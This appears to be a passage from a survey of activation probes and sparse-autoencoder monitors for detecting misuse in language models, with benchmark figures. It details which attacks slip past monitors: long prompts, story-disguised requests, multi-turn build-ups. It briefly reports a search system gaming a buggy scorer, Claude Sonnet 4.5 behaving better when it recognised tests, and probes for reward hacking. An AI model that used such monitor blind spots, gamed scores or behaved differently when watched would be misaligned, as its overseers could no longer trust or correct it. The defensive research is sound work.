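The monitored model computes activations for any text it processes, so the texts used to train a probe can come from other sources. A developer can run old transcripts through a new model and train a probe before the new model has any users.

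A probe may also learn the wrong thing from its examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when training probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They had GPT-4o write the training examples, but its first attempts relied too much on particular words, so a probe could have learned to look for "minor" or "trivial" instead of detecting how much was at stake. They changed how GPT-4o generated the examples, then removed those that a simple word-counting program could classify too easily.

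McKenzie and colleagues tested the probes, which read layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B, on six outside datasets, including medical notes and hostile prompts. The best probes had about the same AUROC as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but needed roughly a millionth of the computation because the model had already produced the activations. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe found only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best text monitor found 55%. Adding as few as 32 examples from the probe's intended setting noticeably improved the results.

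### Combining the token scores

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several ways to combine token scores when they built probes for Google DeepMind. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of tokens and *x*ⱼ is the activation at token *j*. Some probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, whose output is *y*ⱼ. The vectors *w*, *q* and *v* are learned, and a probe with several heads has a separate *q* and *v* for each head *h*.

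| Probe | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean linear | (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w* · *x*ⱼ |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | maxⱼ *e*ⱼ, where *e*ⱼ = α(*w* · *x*ⱼ) + (1 − α)*e*ⱼ₋₁ and *e*₀ = 0 |
| Attention | Σₕ [Σⱼ exp(*q*ₕ · *y*ⱼ)(*v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ₕ · *y*ⱼ)] |
| MultiMax | Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ) |
| Rolling-window attention | The highest value, over all windows of 10 neighbouring tokens, of Σⱼ exp(*q* · *y*ⱼ)(*v* · *y*ⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *y*ⱼ) |

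The mean linear probe gives every token equal weight. The EMA probe keeps a running score in which recent tokens count most, and outputs its highest value. Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5, so each new token contributes half of the running score. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight heavily, much as a transformer's attention heads do, except that the probe's query is fixed after training. MultiMax uses only the highest-scoring token for each head. Rolling-window attention computes a weighted average within each short window and then takes the highest average. The table shows this probe with one head, but Kramár and colleagues used ten by default.

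Suppose a probe scores each token in a 10,000-token text, and an alarm goes off above 0. In this text, 20 consecutive tokens contain a harmful request. The probe scores those tokens +5 and all the others −1. In a harmless text of the same length, it scores one stray token +3 and all the others −1.

| Method | Harmful text | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 5 | 3 |
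| EMA with α = 0.5 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Ten-token rolling mean | 5 | −0.6 |

The mean misses the harmful request, which would have to fill more than a sixth of the text to bring the average above 0. The maximum and the EMA both catch it but also raise a false alarm over the stray token. The EMA does so because a single token makes up half of its running score. Only the rolling mean classifies both texts correctly. A window inside the harmful passage averages +5, while the window around the stray token averages (3 − 9)/10 = −0.6. A threshold above 3 would also stop the maximum's false alarm in this example. But the highest stray score tends to rise in longer texts, so a threshold that works at 10,000 tokens may fail at a million.

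An attention probe can fail on long texts in the same way as the mean. For example, a probe might give each harmful token 20 times the weight of an ordinary one. A text with 20 harmful tokens would then score 3.1 if it were 200 tokens long, but −0.77 if it were 10,000 tokens long, because the small weights on thousands of ordinary tokens add up. Training only on short texts would not expose this weakness.

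The best method also depends on the property the probe is meant to detect. In the study of high-stakes conversations, the mean was among the three best methods, along with attention and a similar weighted average. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the mean did well because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. A request to steal passwords, however, may take up a single sentence, so averaging over the whole session hides it.

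All these probes can update their scores as each token arrives, without going back over earlier tokens, even in the online shop's 60,000-token session. An attention probe only has to store the two running sums in its formula for each head, and MultiMax only the highest value so far.

EMA probes came from earlier work on detecting jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In Anthropic's *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), linear probes performed about as well as a separate text classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, and added almost no computation.

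### The Gemini study: from short texts to long ones

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard because harmful requests resemble both legitimate security work and ordinary programming. For example, a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw should not raise an alarm.

They trained the probes on short texts only. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and at 4,096 numbers per token and 2 bytes per number, one such prompt would produce about 8 GB of activations from a single layer. In their experiments, training on long prompts as well cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. They therefore needed a probe that could learn from short texts and still work on long ones.

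| Kind of text | Training | Choosing the threshold | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long ordinary coding requests | No | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks disguised as stories | No | No | Yes |

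No prompt appeared in more than one column, and even the same kind of text could come from different sources. The ordinary requests used to choose the threshold were unrelated to coding, while those in the test were all about coding. The team made the long attacks by inserting harmful requests before, after or between large collections of computer code. For the disguised attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story, and another AI check confirmed that the resulting answer was still harmful.

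Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into a weighted average to compare methods by a single number. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare and false alarms affect many users. They gave false alarms on harmless security questions less weight than missed attacks.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary requests | Weighted error |
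|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| EMA probe | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 5.2% | 44.8% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Rolling-window attention (selected) | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
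| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The mean linear probe missed nearly every attack hidden in a long prompt but only 14% of those in short prompts. The EMA and MultiMax probes caught almost all the attacks in long prompts but flagged many ordinary requests, as in the stray token example. The EMA probe also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Rolling-window attention missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts with a false alarm rate of about 1%, although its training data contained no long texts.

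The last three rows are text monitors, general Gemini models that received the user's prompt and instructions for classifying it. The selected probe did better than Flash-Lite, the smallest of them, and came close to Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their other probes outperformed all the language models, but its weighted error in their results is 2.5%, higher than that of Flash or Pro. They also warn that many of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Using the selected probe for clear cases and Flash for uncertain ones gave a lower error than either alone.

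The probe's design mattered much more than its random starting point. The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate data. This typically reduced the weighted error by 0.3 percentage points, while the gap between the mean linear probe and the best design was 3.9 points. An attention probe trained directly on long texts also worked well, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but at 22 times the training cost.

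Kramár and colleagues also searched for better designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 versions and arrived at variants of MultiMax on its own. The best performed statistically indistinguishably from rolling-window attention, so several designs may be close to the best this training data allows. In a related search for new jailbreaks, the scoring program mistakenly counted a missing answer as a successful attack, and AlphaEvolve wrote prompts so long that they crashed the server.

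All the methods made substantial errors. Of those that flagged fewer than 10% of long ordinary requests, the best missed 21% of the disguised attacks. The selected probe missed 42% of the disguised attacks and 26% of the attacks that built up over several turns. It also flagged 7% of the short harmless security questions and 11% of the longer harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who keep adapting to the monitor. They tested the methods only on what users send to the model, so the study doesn't show whether a probe could catch a model that starts to misbehave in its own output.

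### Labels that mark the harmful passage

The Gemini probes learned from one label for each prompt or conversation. Because of the one request for passwords in the online shop's session, such a label would mark all 60,000 tokens as harmful, including the dozens of innocent edits before the request and any refusal after it.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) instead labelled each passage separately in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their Iris Cyber Probe monitors Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter language model. The probe covers both users' requests and the model's responses, including its reasoning and the commands it runs.

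A language model first divided each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A second step judged every chunk by answering a fixed set of questions about the company's cyber policy. If an answer was uncertain, this step used more specific questions or followed both possible paths. A chunk received a label only if all remaining paths led to the same verdict, and unlabelled chunks served only as context. A harmful chunk could include the reasoning that led to a harmful command, so training didn't penalise the probe for raising an alarm before the command ran.

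The training set contained 52,387 conversations, with about 2.1 billion tokens in total. These were divided into just over a million labelled chunks, of which about 234,000 were harmful. Some conversations came from real use and some from outside suppliers. In the rest, an AI agent played an attacker who tried to get another model to carry out harmful tasks. The attacker could send messages, alter the results of the other model's commands, or go back to an earlier point and try again.

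A chunk label applies to many tokens, some of which may show no sign of harm. During training, the probe therefore gives the highest-scoring tokens in a chunk the most weight:

chunk loss = Σⱼ αⱼ × (loss at token *j*), where α = softmax(scores / η)

The constant η controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. If three tokens score 0, 0 and 2 and η is 0.5, the last token gets 96% of the weight. Alfano and colleagues used 0.1, which concentrates the weight further. In harmful chunks, this weighting trains the probe to score at least one token high, and in harmless chunks it lowers the score of the token most likely to cause a false alarm.

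To isolate the effect of the labels, Alfano and colleagues trained the same probe with chunk labels and with whole-session labels. They scored both versions by AUROC over false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled to the ordinary AUROC scale. In one of three matched comparisons, chunk labels raised the score from 0.65 to 0.90 for locating harmful requests and from 0.62 to 0.86 for locating harmful assistance. Whole-session labels were slightly better for detecting whether a session contained any harm, at 0.96 compared with 0.94. An operator who only wants to review suspicious accounts could therefore use whole-session labels, which take less work to produce, but stopping a particular command requires chunk labels.

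### A probe with memory

Iris reads the 5,120 numbers that enter one of Beam's middle layers and compresses them to 64. It then updates a memory of 128 numbers using a minGRU, a simple kind of recurrent network. Each number in the memory changes according to the formula:

new memory = (1 − *g*) × old memory + *g* × candidate

The probe computes both the gate *g* and the candidate from the current token. This resembles the EMA, except that the gate can vary from token to token while the EMA's proportion is fixed. Suppose a suspicious request has raised one number in the memory to 4, and the next token is harmless, with a candidate of −1. A gate of 0.02 leaves the number at 3.9, while an EMA with α = 0.5 would lower it to 1.5. Iris can therefore carry evidence from a request into the agent's later actions. The whole probe has about 350,000 parameters.

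Alfano and colleagues compared Iris with three text monitors. One was Kimi K3, a general language model that received the cyber policy and scored each chunk along with the conversation before it. They set each monitor's thresholds on separate data so that it would flag at most 5%, or at most 1%, of harmless sessions. The test set contained 6,282 new sessions.

| | Iris, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Iris, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
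|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful sessions flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

At the 5% setting, Iris found far more of the harmful chunks than Kimi K3 but only slightly more of the harmful sessions, so its main advantage was in locating the harm within a session. Part of the difference arose because Iris flagged more chunks overall, including harmless ones. But Iris still did better when Alfano and colleagues compared the monitors across the same range of false positive rates, scoring 0.88 to Kimi K3's 0.78.

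Most of the false alarms on chunks came from sessions that contained harm. Iris flagged 21% of the chunks labeled harmless in those sessions, but only 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless ones. When Alfano and colleagues read some of the supposed false alarms from harmful sessions, many looked harmful, so the labels probably contain mistakes.

The labels also give Iris an advantage, because the same automated process produced them for both training and testing. Iris was trained on a million of these labels, while Kimi K3 had only the written policy and one attempt per chunk. The comparison shows that a small specialised model can beat a general model used in a simple way, but it doesn't show that activations contain information missing from the text.

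Memory accounted for some of the result. A version of the probe without memory found 83.3% of the harmful chunks at the 5% setting. Mamba-2, another recurrent design, performed about as well as Iris, so having some form of memory seems to matter more than the choice of minGRU.

Iris raised its first alarm before or during the first harmful chunk in 1,865 (66%) of the 2,828 harmful sessions. It raised its first alarm later in 795 sessions and never raised one in the other 168. A delay may matter little in an attack that takes hours, but an agent can send a list of passwords with one command, before a late alarm comes.

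### Results outside the main test

To find out how often Iris would interrupt ordinary work, Alfano and colleagues ran it on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations with coding agents. The longest session had just over a million tokens. At the 5% setting, Iris flagged 0.56% of the sessions, or about 18, far fewer than in the main test, which included harmless sessions chosen to be difficult. Kimi K3 flagged only one session, but it judged each session as a whole, whereas Iris could raise an alarm at any token.

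Iris did less well on isolated requests. Alfano and colleagues tested it on 1,000 short harmful requests and 750 harmless ones from CyberSecEval, a security benchmark from Meta. Over all thresholds, its AUROC of 0.962 was slightly higher than those of the three text monitors, but all three did better at false positive rates below 10%. At the 5% setting, Iris found 78.7% of the harmful requests with false alarms on 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 found 75.5% with false alarms on 2.9%. Iris was trained mainly on long agent sessions, and a single question contains little information for its memory to use.

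Training data from the right setting mattered for Iris too. When Alfano and colleagues trained it only on conversations produced by their AI attacker, it scored 0.94 on new conversations of the same kind but 0.70 on conversations from real use and outside suppliers. Training on about the same amount of data from all the sources raised the 0.70 to 0.84 and barely changed the 0.94. Accuracy kept improving as the number of labelled chunks grew, with no clear sign of levelling off at a million.

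Iris performed well against recorded attacks. The security company Gray Swan had run an automated attacker against Beam, and the attacker succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts. When Alfano and colleagues replayed those successes, Iris flagged 1,171 before the answer began and another 24 during it, which would have reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But Iris still missed at least one successful attack on 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, and a determined attacker needs only one method that works. Gray Swan's attacker also had no chance to adapt to Iris.

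Speed tests used Beam on four Nvidia B300 GPUs with 64 users at once, and each token reached the user only after the probe had scored it. When Iris shared one of the four GPUs, the system produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth GPU for the probe alone, the loss in tokens per second was 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about a fifth.

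Little of this overhead comes from the probe's arithmetic. Iris needs about 690,000 operations per token, while Beam, which uses about 23 billion of its parameters for each token, needs roughly 46 billion. Most of the remaining overhead comes from moving activations, scheduling the work and holding back tokens until their scores arrive.

### Learning from successful runs alone

Training Iris required hundreds of thousands of harmful examples, and no such collection exists for rare or new kinds of failure. Recent work on robots avoids this problem by training a probe to recognize normal progress. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) monitored π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot arm's movements.

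They trained a linear probe only on successful runs, to predict how much of the task remained. The labels required no human judgement. In a successful run of *T* steps, the remaining share at step *t* is 1 − *t*/*T*, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. During a new run, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with the share that would normally remain at that point:

alarm score = estimated share remaining − (1 − *t* / average length of a successful run)

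Suppose successful runs take 100 steps on average. At step 60, 40% of the task should remain. If the probe estimates that 70% remains, the alarm score is 0.3, which suggests the robot is stuck or has gone wrong. A robot that is ahead of schedule never triggers an alarm.

In simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the progress probe on 300 successful runs of six tasks and tested it on 600 new ones, half of which failed. It distinguished failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.93 for the best monitor trained on examples of failure. On tasks absent from training, the probe scored 0.90, about the same as that monitor. Two monitors that flagged unusual camera images fell from about 0.88 to 0.67, probably because almost everything about a new task looks unusual.

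The probe took 0.026 milliseconds per reading, compared with 550 for Robometer, a separate model with 4 billion parameters that estimates progress from video. But its warnings often came late. At a 5% false positive rate, it had caught 19% of the failures by the halfway point of a run and 64% by the end.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the monitors on 120 runs of six tasks with a real robot arm, measuring how well each distinguished failed moments from successful ones. They report an average AUROC of 0.78 for the probe and 0.75 for a version of Robometer trained on the same tasks, although the simple averages of the six listed results are 0.72 and 0.70. The probe reached 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy without spilling it, but only 0.26, worse than guessing, for pouring coffee beans. Spilling a few beans may hardly change the model's activations, and the robot can spill them without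 falling behind schedule.

This last failure shows that the probe detects when a task falls behind schedule, but not when the robot completes it in the wrong way. A probe like this would also miss a coding agent that sends passwords to a stranger without delay.

### Probes in use

Several developers report that they use probes outside the laboratory:

- **Google** runs probes for cyber misuse in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed this deployment, which they worked on with another team at Google.
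- **Anthropic** combines linear probes with separate text classifiers to stop jailbreaks, as it describes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). It smooths the token scores during training, much as a rolling mean does. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a review of that month's research, lists systems at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind that use a probe as the first check.
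- **OpenAI** uses probes to watch AI agents inside the company for misaligned or unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) calls them "Layer 0" of a system that continues with AI reviewers and ends with people. According to Alfano and colleagues, OpenAI has also published a probe design that combines attention with a gradual decay of older evidence and learns from one label per turn.
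- **Goodfire** has built cyber monitors for Kimi K3 and connected them to the software that serves the model, according to Alfano and colleagues, though it has not released that software. It has also built probes for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a better score, as it reports in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026).
- **Rakuten**, a Japanese internet company, works with Goodfire to detect personal data in individual tokens before its systems pass the text to outside providers. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a set of notes on a podcast with Goodfire staff, explains that the developers could not train on real customers' data. They had to use artificial examples that would carry over to real messages in both English and Japanese.

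## Sparse autoencoders and other feature dictionaries

A probe detects only the property a developer trained it to detect. If the online shop also wanted to know when its agent promises refunds or insults a customer, it would need new labelled examples and a new probe for each behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might avoid this work. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many of these entries, called features, match concepts that people can name, so an operator could build new rules from existing features.

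### How a sparse autoencoder works

Language models seem to represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers. Each number therefore plays a part in many concepts and seldom means anything on its own. An SAE tries to separate the concepts again. *Mood Matters* (2026) gives the usual formulas for its two halves, the encoder and the decoder:

*f* = σ(*W*enc · *x* + *b*enc)

*x̂* = *W*dec · *f* + *b*dec

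The encoder turns the activation *x* into *f*, a list with one strength for every feature in the dictionary. The function σ sets most of these strengths to 0, for instance by keeping only the 64 largest. Each feature has a direction, a vector with as many entries as *x*. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds the results to get *x̂*, the reconstruction of *x*.

Training needs no labels. It adjusts both halves to make a loss like this one as small as possible:

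loss = squared distance between *x* and *x̂* + λ × number of features in use

The constant λ is the price of using one more feature. Suppose the activation for "server" in the shop example has only four numbers, (3.9, 5.5, 1.8, 0.8). For a feature that stands for passwords, the encoder might compute 0.8 × 3.9 + 0.4 × 5.5 − 0.32 = 5. Two other features also get strengths above 0:

| Feature | Strength | Direction | Strength × direction |
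|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 0, 0) |
| Sending data elsewhere | 2.5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1.5, 2, 0) |
| Diagnostic code | 1 | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) |
| Reconstruction | | | (3.8, 5.5, 2, 0.6) |

The reconstruction differs from the activation by (0.1, 0, −0.2, 0.2), a squared distance of 0.09. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.09 + 0.3 = 0.39. Leaving out "diagnostic code" would raise the loss to 1.69. Adding a fourth feature that removed the remaining error would raise it to 0.40, so minimizing the loss leaves that feature out, even if the error contains information a monitor needs.

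Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) describe one they trained at OpenAI for GPT-4o. It has about 512,000 features, 64 of which are active at each token. They trained it on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of conversations.

### Where the names come from

Training produces numbered features without names. Another language model usually names them. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the procedure. The model receives texts in which the feature is strong, texts in which it is weaker and random texts in which it is absent, then writes a short description of what activates it. To test the description, a model uses it to predict the feature's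 strength in new texts. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true strengths.

These names can be wrong or too broad. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that picked out Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the descriptions for Italy would have missed it. A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. A rule built on that name would fail for French users without warning.

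The reconstruction error matters too. Smith and colleagues trained two probes to detect harmful requests, one on the original activations and one on the SAE's reconstructions of them. On familiar kinds of prompts, the reconstruction probe's AUROC was only 0.002 lower. On new kinds of prompts, including unfamiliar jailbreaks, it was 0.048 lower, so the SAE had discarded information that helped the probe generalise.

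### The promise of a shared vocabulary

With good features, the shop could write a rule such as "hold the edit if 'passwords' and 'sending data elsewhere' are both active". Its legal and security teams could write their own rules from the same dictionary without training anything. A reviewer would also see which concepts triggered the alarm, not just a score of 0.93.

Most researchers have tested an easier method than writing rules from feature names alone. They give a classifier labelled examples, let it choose and weight the most useful features, and compare it with a probe trained directly on the activations. If the classifier does worse than the probe even with labelled examples, rules that people write from the names alone are unlikely to do better.

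### Feature-based probes against direct probes

Kantamneni and colleagues made the broadest comparison, on 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences or text written by ChatGPT. For each task, they tried five kinds of classifier trained on raw activations and kept whichever did best on separate validation data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes as additional options. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without SAE probes.

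SAE probes brought no improvement on average when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. They also generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression to altered prompts, such as translations. The researchers had expected SAE features to help under these harder conditions, where a direct probe might learn accidental patterns.

These probes read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues instead took each feature's highest strength over the whole text, SAE probes beat the direct probes on 19.6% of a random subset of tasks, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a direct probe that also reads every token, called an attention probe. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

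Smith and colleagues focused on one safety task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to find synonyms for words in a dangerous question. The direct probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on this test. No single feature could fit even the training data. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did worse than the direct probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on conversations closed about half the gap.

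The direct probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement, so this test could only show whether SAEs performed as well. SAEs also helped improve the direct probe's training data. In an early version, only the harmless examples included questions, which Smith and colleagues noticed because one of the best SAE features for separating the two groups responded to question marks. They corrected the data for both methods.

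Tillman and Mossing got better results for features when they tested probes on GPT-4o for detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. SAE probes that used each feature's highest strength over the text generally beat direct probes that read the last token, except on film reviews with few training examples. When the test texts differed from the training texts in language or format, SAE probes generalised worse than direct probes in two of four cases. They did not include attention probes as a baseline. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, adding that baseline removed more than half of the SAE wins.

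Tillman and Mossing did as well with a simpler method and less data. They added a question after the text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a direct probe on the model's activations at the end of the question. This takes an extra run of the model, so it suits a second check better than constant monitoring.

The clearest commercial success for features is Rakuten's detector of personal data, which was trained on synthetic examples. Goodfire developed the method and reports the results itself in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). It trained an SAE with 32,768 features on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs beside Rakuten's main one. The SAE probe found more of the personal data in real messages than direct probes did, including attention probes, and its accuracy fell less from synthetic to real data.

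A small text classifier that Goodfire trained for the same task found as many exact matches as the SAE probe and more partial ones. On English text alone, the SAE probe did not beat the direct probe. Goodfire suggests that its smaller dictionary, the Japanese text and the need to judge individual tokens may explain why its results differ from earlier ones. The SAE probe's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 96%, compared with 51% when Llama itself answered in words.

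Newer dictionaries have not changed the overall result much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a design that beats earlier SAEs on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, but improves on them only marginally on the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected.

### GateWatch: a few features and a few logic gates

An SAE probe may combine hundreds of features, which makes its decisions hard to follow even if every feature has a good name. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, instead build a classifier from a handful of features joined by AND, OR, NOT and XOR (exactly one of two). Each feature becomes a yes-or-no question, such as whether it was active at the last token or at any token so far. In their example, "Get your free prize" triggers a spam rule because a feature for offers was active somewhere in the message and a feature for addressing someone personally was not active at the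 last token.

GateWatch needs labelled examples to build a rule. It ranks features by how much more often they are active in one class than in the other, then searches for small circuits and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Spanioli and David tested it on 24 of the 113 tasks, with Gemma-2-9B and at most five gates per rule.

| Classifier | What it reads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
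| Best direct probe | Layer 20, last token | 83.84% |
| Full SAE probe | Layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| GateWatch | All 42 layers, all tokens | 80.49% |
| GateWatch with the same access as the probes | Layer 20, last token | 74.02% |

The rules used 3.8 features on average. They scored 1.17 percentage points below the full SAE probe, a difference small enough to be chance, and 3.35 points below the best direct probe. But GateWatch had access to far more of the model than the direct probe did. With the same access, it scored nearly 10 points below the direct probe, which is a better estimate of how much performance is lost by making the rules readable.

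The loss comes from describing a text with about four features, not from the logic gates. When Spanioli and David gave other kinds of classifier the same features, these scored between 80.39% and 80.61%. So few features can be enough for tasks that depend on which concepts appear, such as spam or sentiment, where GateWatch beat the full SAE probe by 2.57 points. It scored 5.58 points below the probe on tasks that depend on how statements relate to each other, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The shop's problem is partly of this second kind, since code that handles passwords and code that contacts a server are both ordinary unless the first passes the passwords to the second.

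A small GateWatch rule takes up 26 KiB, compared with about 113 MiB for the full SAE probe, and vLLM kept 97% to 98% of its speed with 1,000 rules running. Spanioli and David have not tested whether people understand these rules better than a list of a linear probe's most important features. They also warn that a wrong feature name can make an exact rule misleading.

### GAVEL: choosing the vocabulary first

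In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) chose a vocabulary of 23 concepts themselves instead of discovering one automatically. These concepts, which they call cognitive elements, include "threaten", "build trust" and "payment tools". For each one, they had GPT-4.1 write a few hundred example sentences. They then asked the monitored model to revise each sentence while thinking about the concept, and trained one small network to recognise all 23 concepts from the model's activations.

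People write the rules on top. The rule for phishing, messages that trick people into giving away information, is:

create content AND (click OR provide information OR personal information)

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL's readable rules for nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, using 100 harmful conversations and 500 similar but harmless ones for each kind. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that raise no alarm. The rules averaged 0.96, compared with 0.92 for a classifier trained on the same model's activations to recognise each kind of misuse directly. The classifier was better at detecting attacks on databases, scoring 0.97 to GAVEL's 0.94.

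GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and the test conversations, which probably made the test easier. GAVEL raised false alarms on 8.8% of ordinary conversations from one outside collection and 0.8% of those from another.

Long sessions could make this worse. In these tests, an element counted as present if it had appeared anywhere in the conversation, and no conversation had more than 18 exchanges. In the shop's 60,000-token session, the agent might mention a customer's address early on and write a harmless help page hours later, and the two together would satisfy the phishing rule. Rozenfeld and colleagues note that a rule can use a shorter window, but then it might not catch misuse that builds up slowly.

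Readable rules do let people find such problems before an attacker or a customer does. GAVEL's rule against election propaganda, for example, is "create content AND electoral politics", so anyone can see that it might also flag a neutral guide for voters. Fixing this takes a one-line change. But if the fix needs a concept outside the 23, someone has to collect new examples and retrain the network, so GAVEL's shared vocabulary is limited to the concepts its designers expected rules to need.

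### Why DeepMind's team changed course

DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping for a readable version of any activation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team mostly measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of features. Reconstruction improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. The team learned more from testing SAEs on practical tasks, where the results for probing, removing knowledge from models and steering were mostly disappointing.

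The team now works on safety problems by choosing tasks where it can measure progress on current models and trying the simplest methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAE features worked no better for this than a direction computed directly from examples.

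The podcast host Robert Wiblin says that Neel Nanda, who leads the team, now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to practical tests, arguing that if interpretability methods must beat simpler baselines on task scores, the methods that raise scores will survive whether or not they help anyone understand the model. DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. The practical test seems right at least for monitors, because an operator needs to know how many attacks a monitor will miss.

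Other defenders of dictionaries argue that linear probes can fail badly on new combinations of concepts, even when they work well on familiar ones. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that this can happen when a model packs more concepts into an activation than the activation has numbers. It recommends better dictionaries and better ways of finding the active features, rather than a return to linear probes. Goodfire argues on more practical grounds that a company can reuse a trained SAE's features for many tasks.

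Even DeepMind's team still considers SAEs powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a goal that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. SAEs may also help with monitoring when no examples of the harm exist. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tested detectors that learned only from safe text and flagged whatever looked unusual. For one of them, switching from raw activations to SAE features raised the average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. That is a large gain, but the detector still makes many errors.

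## Decoders that put activations into words

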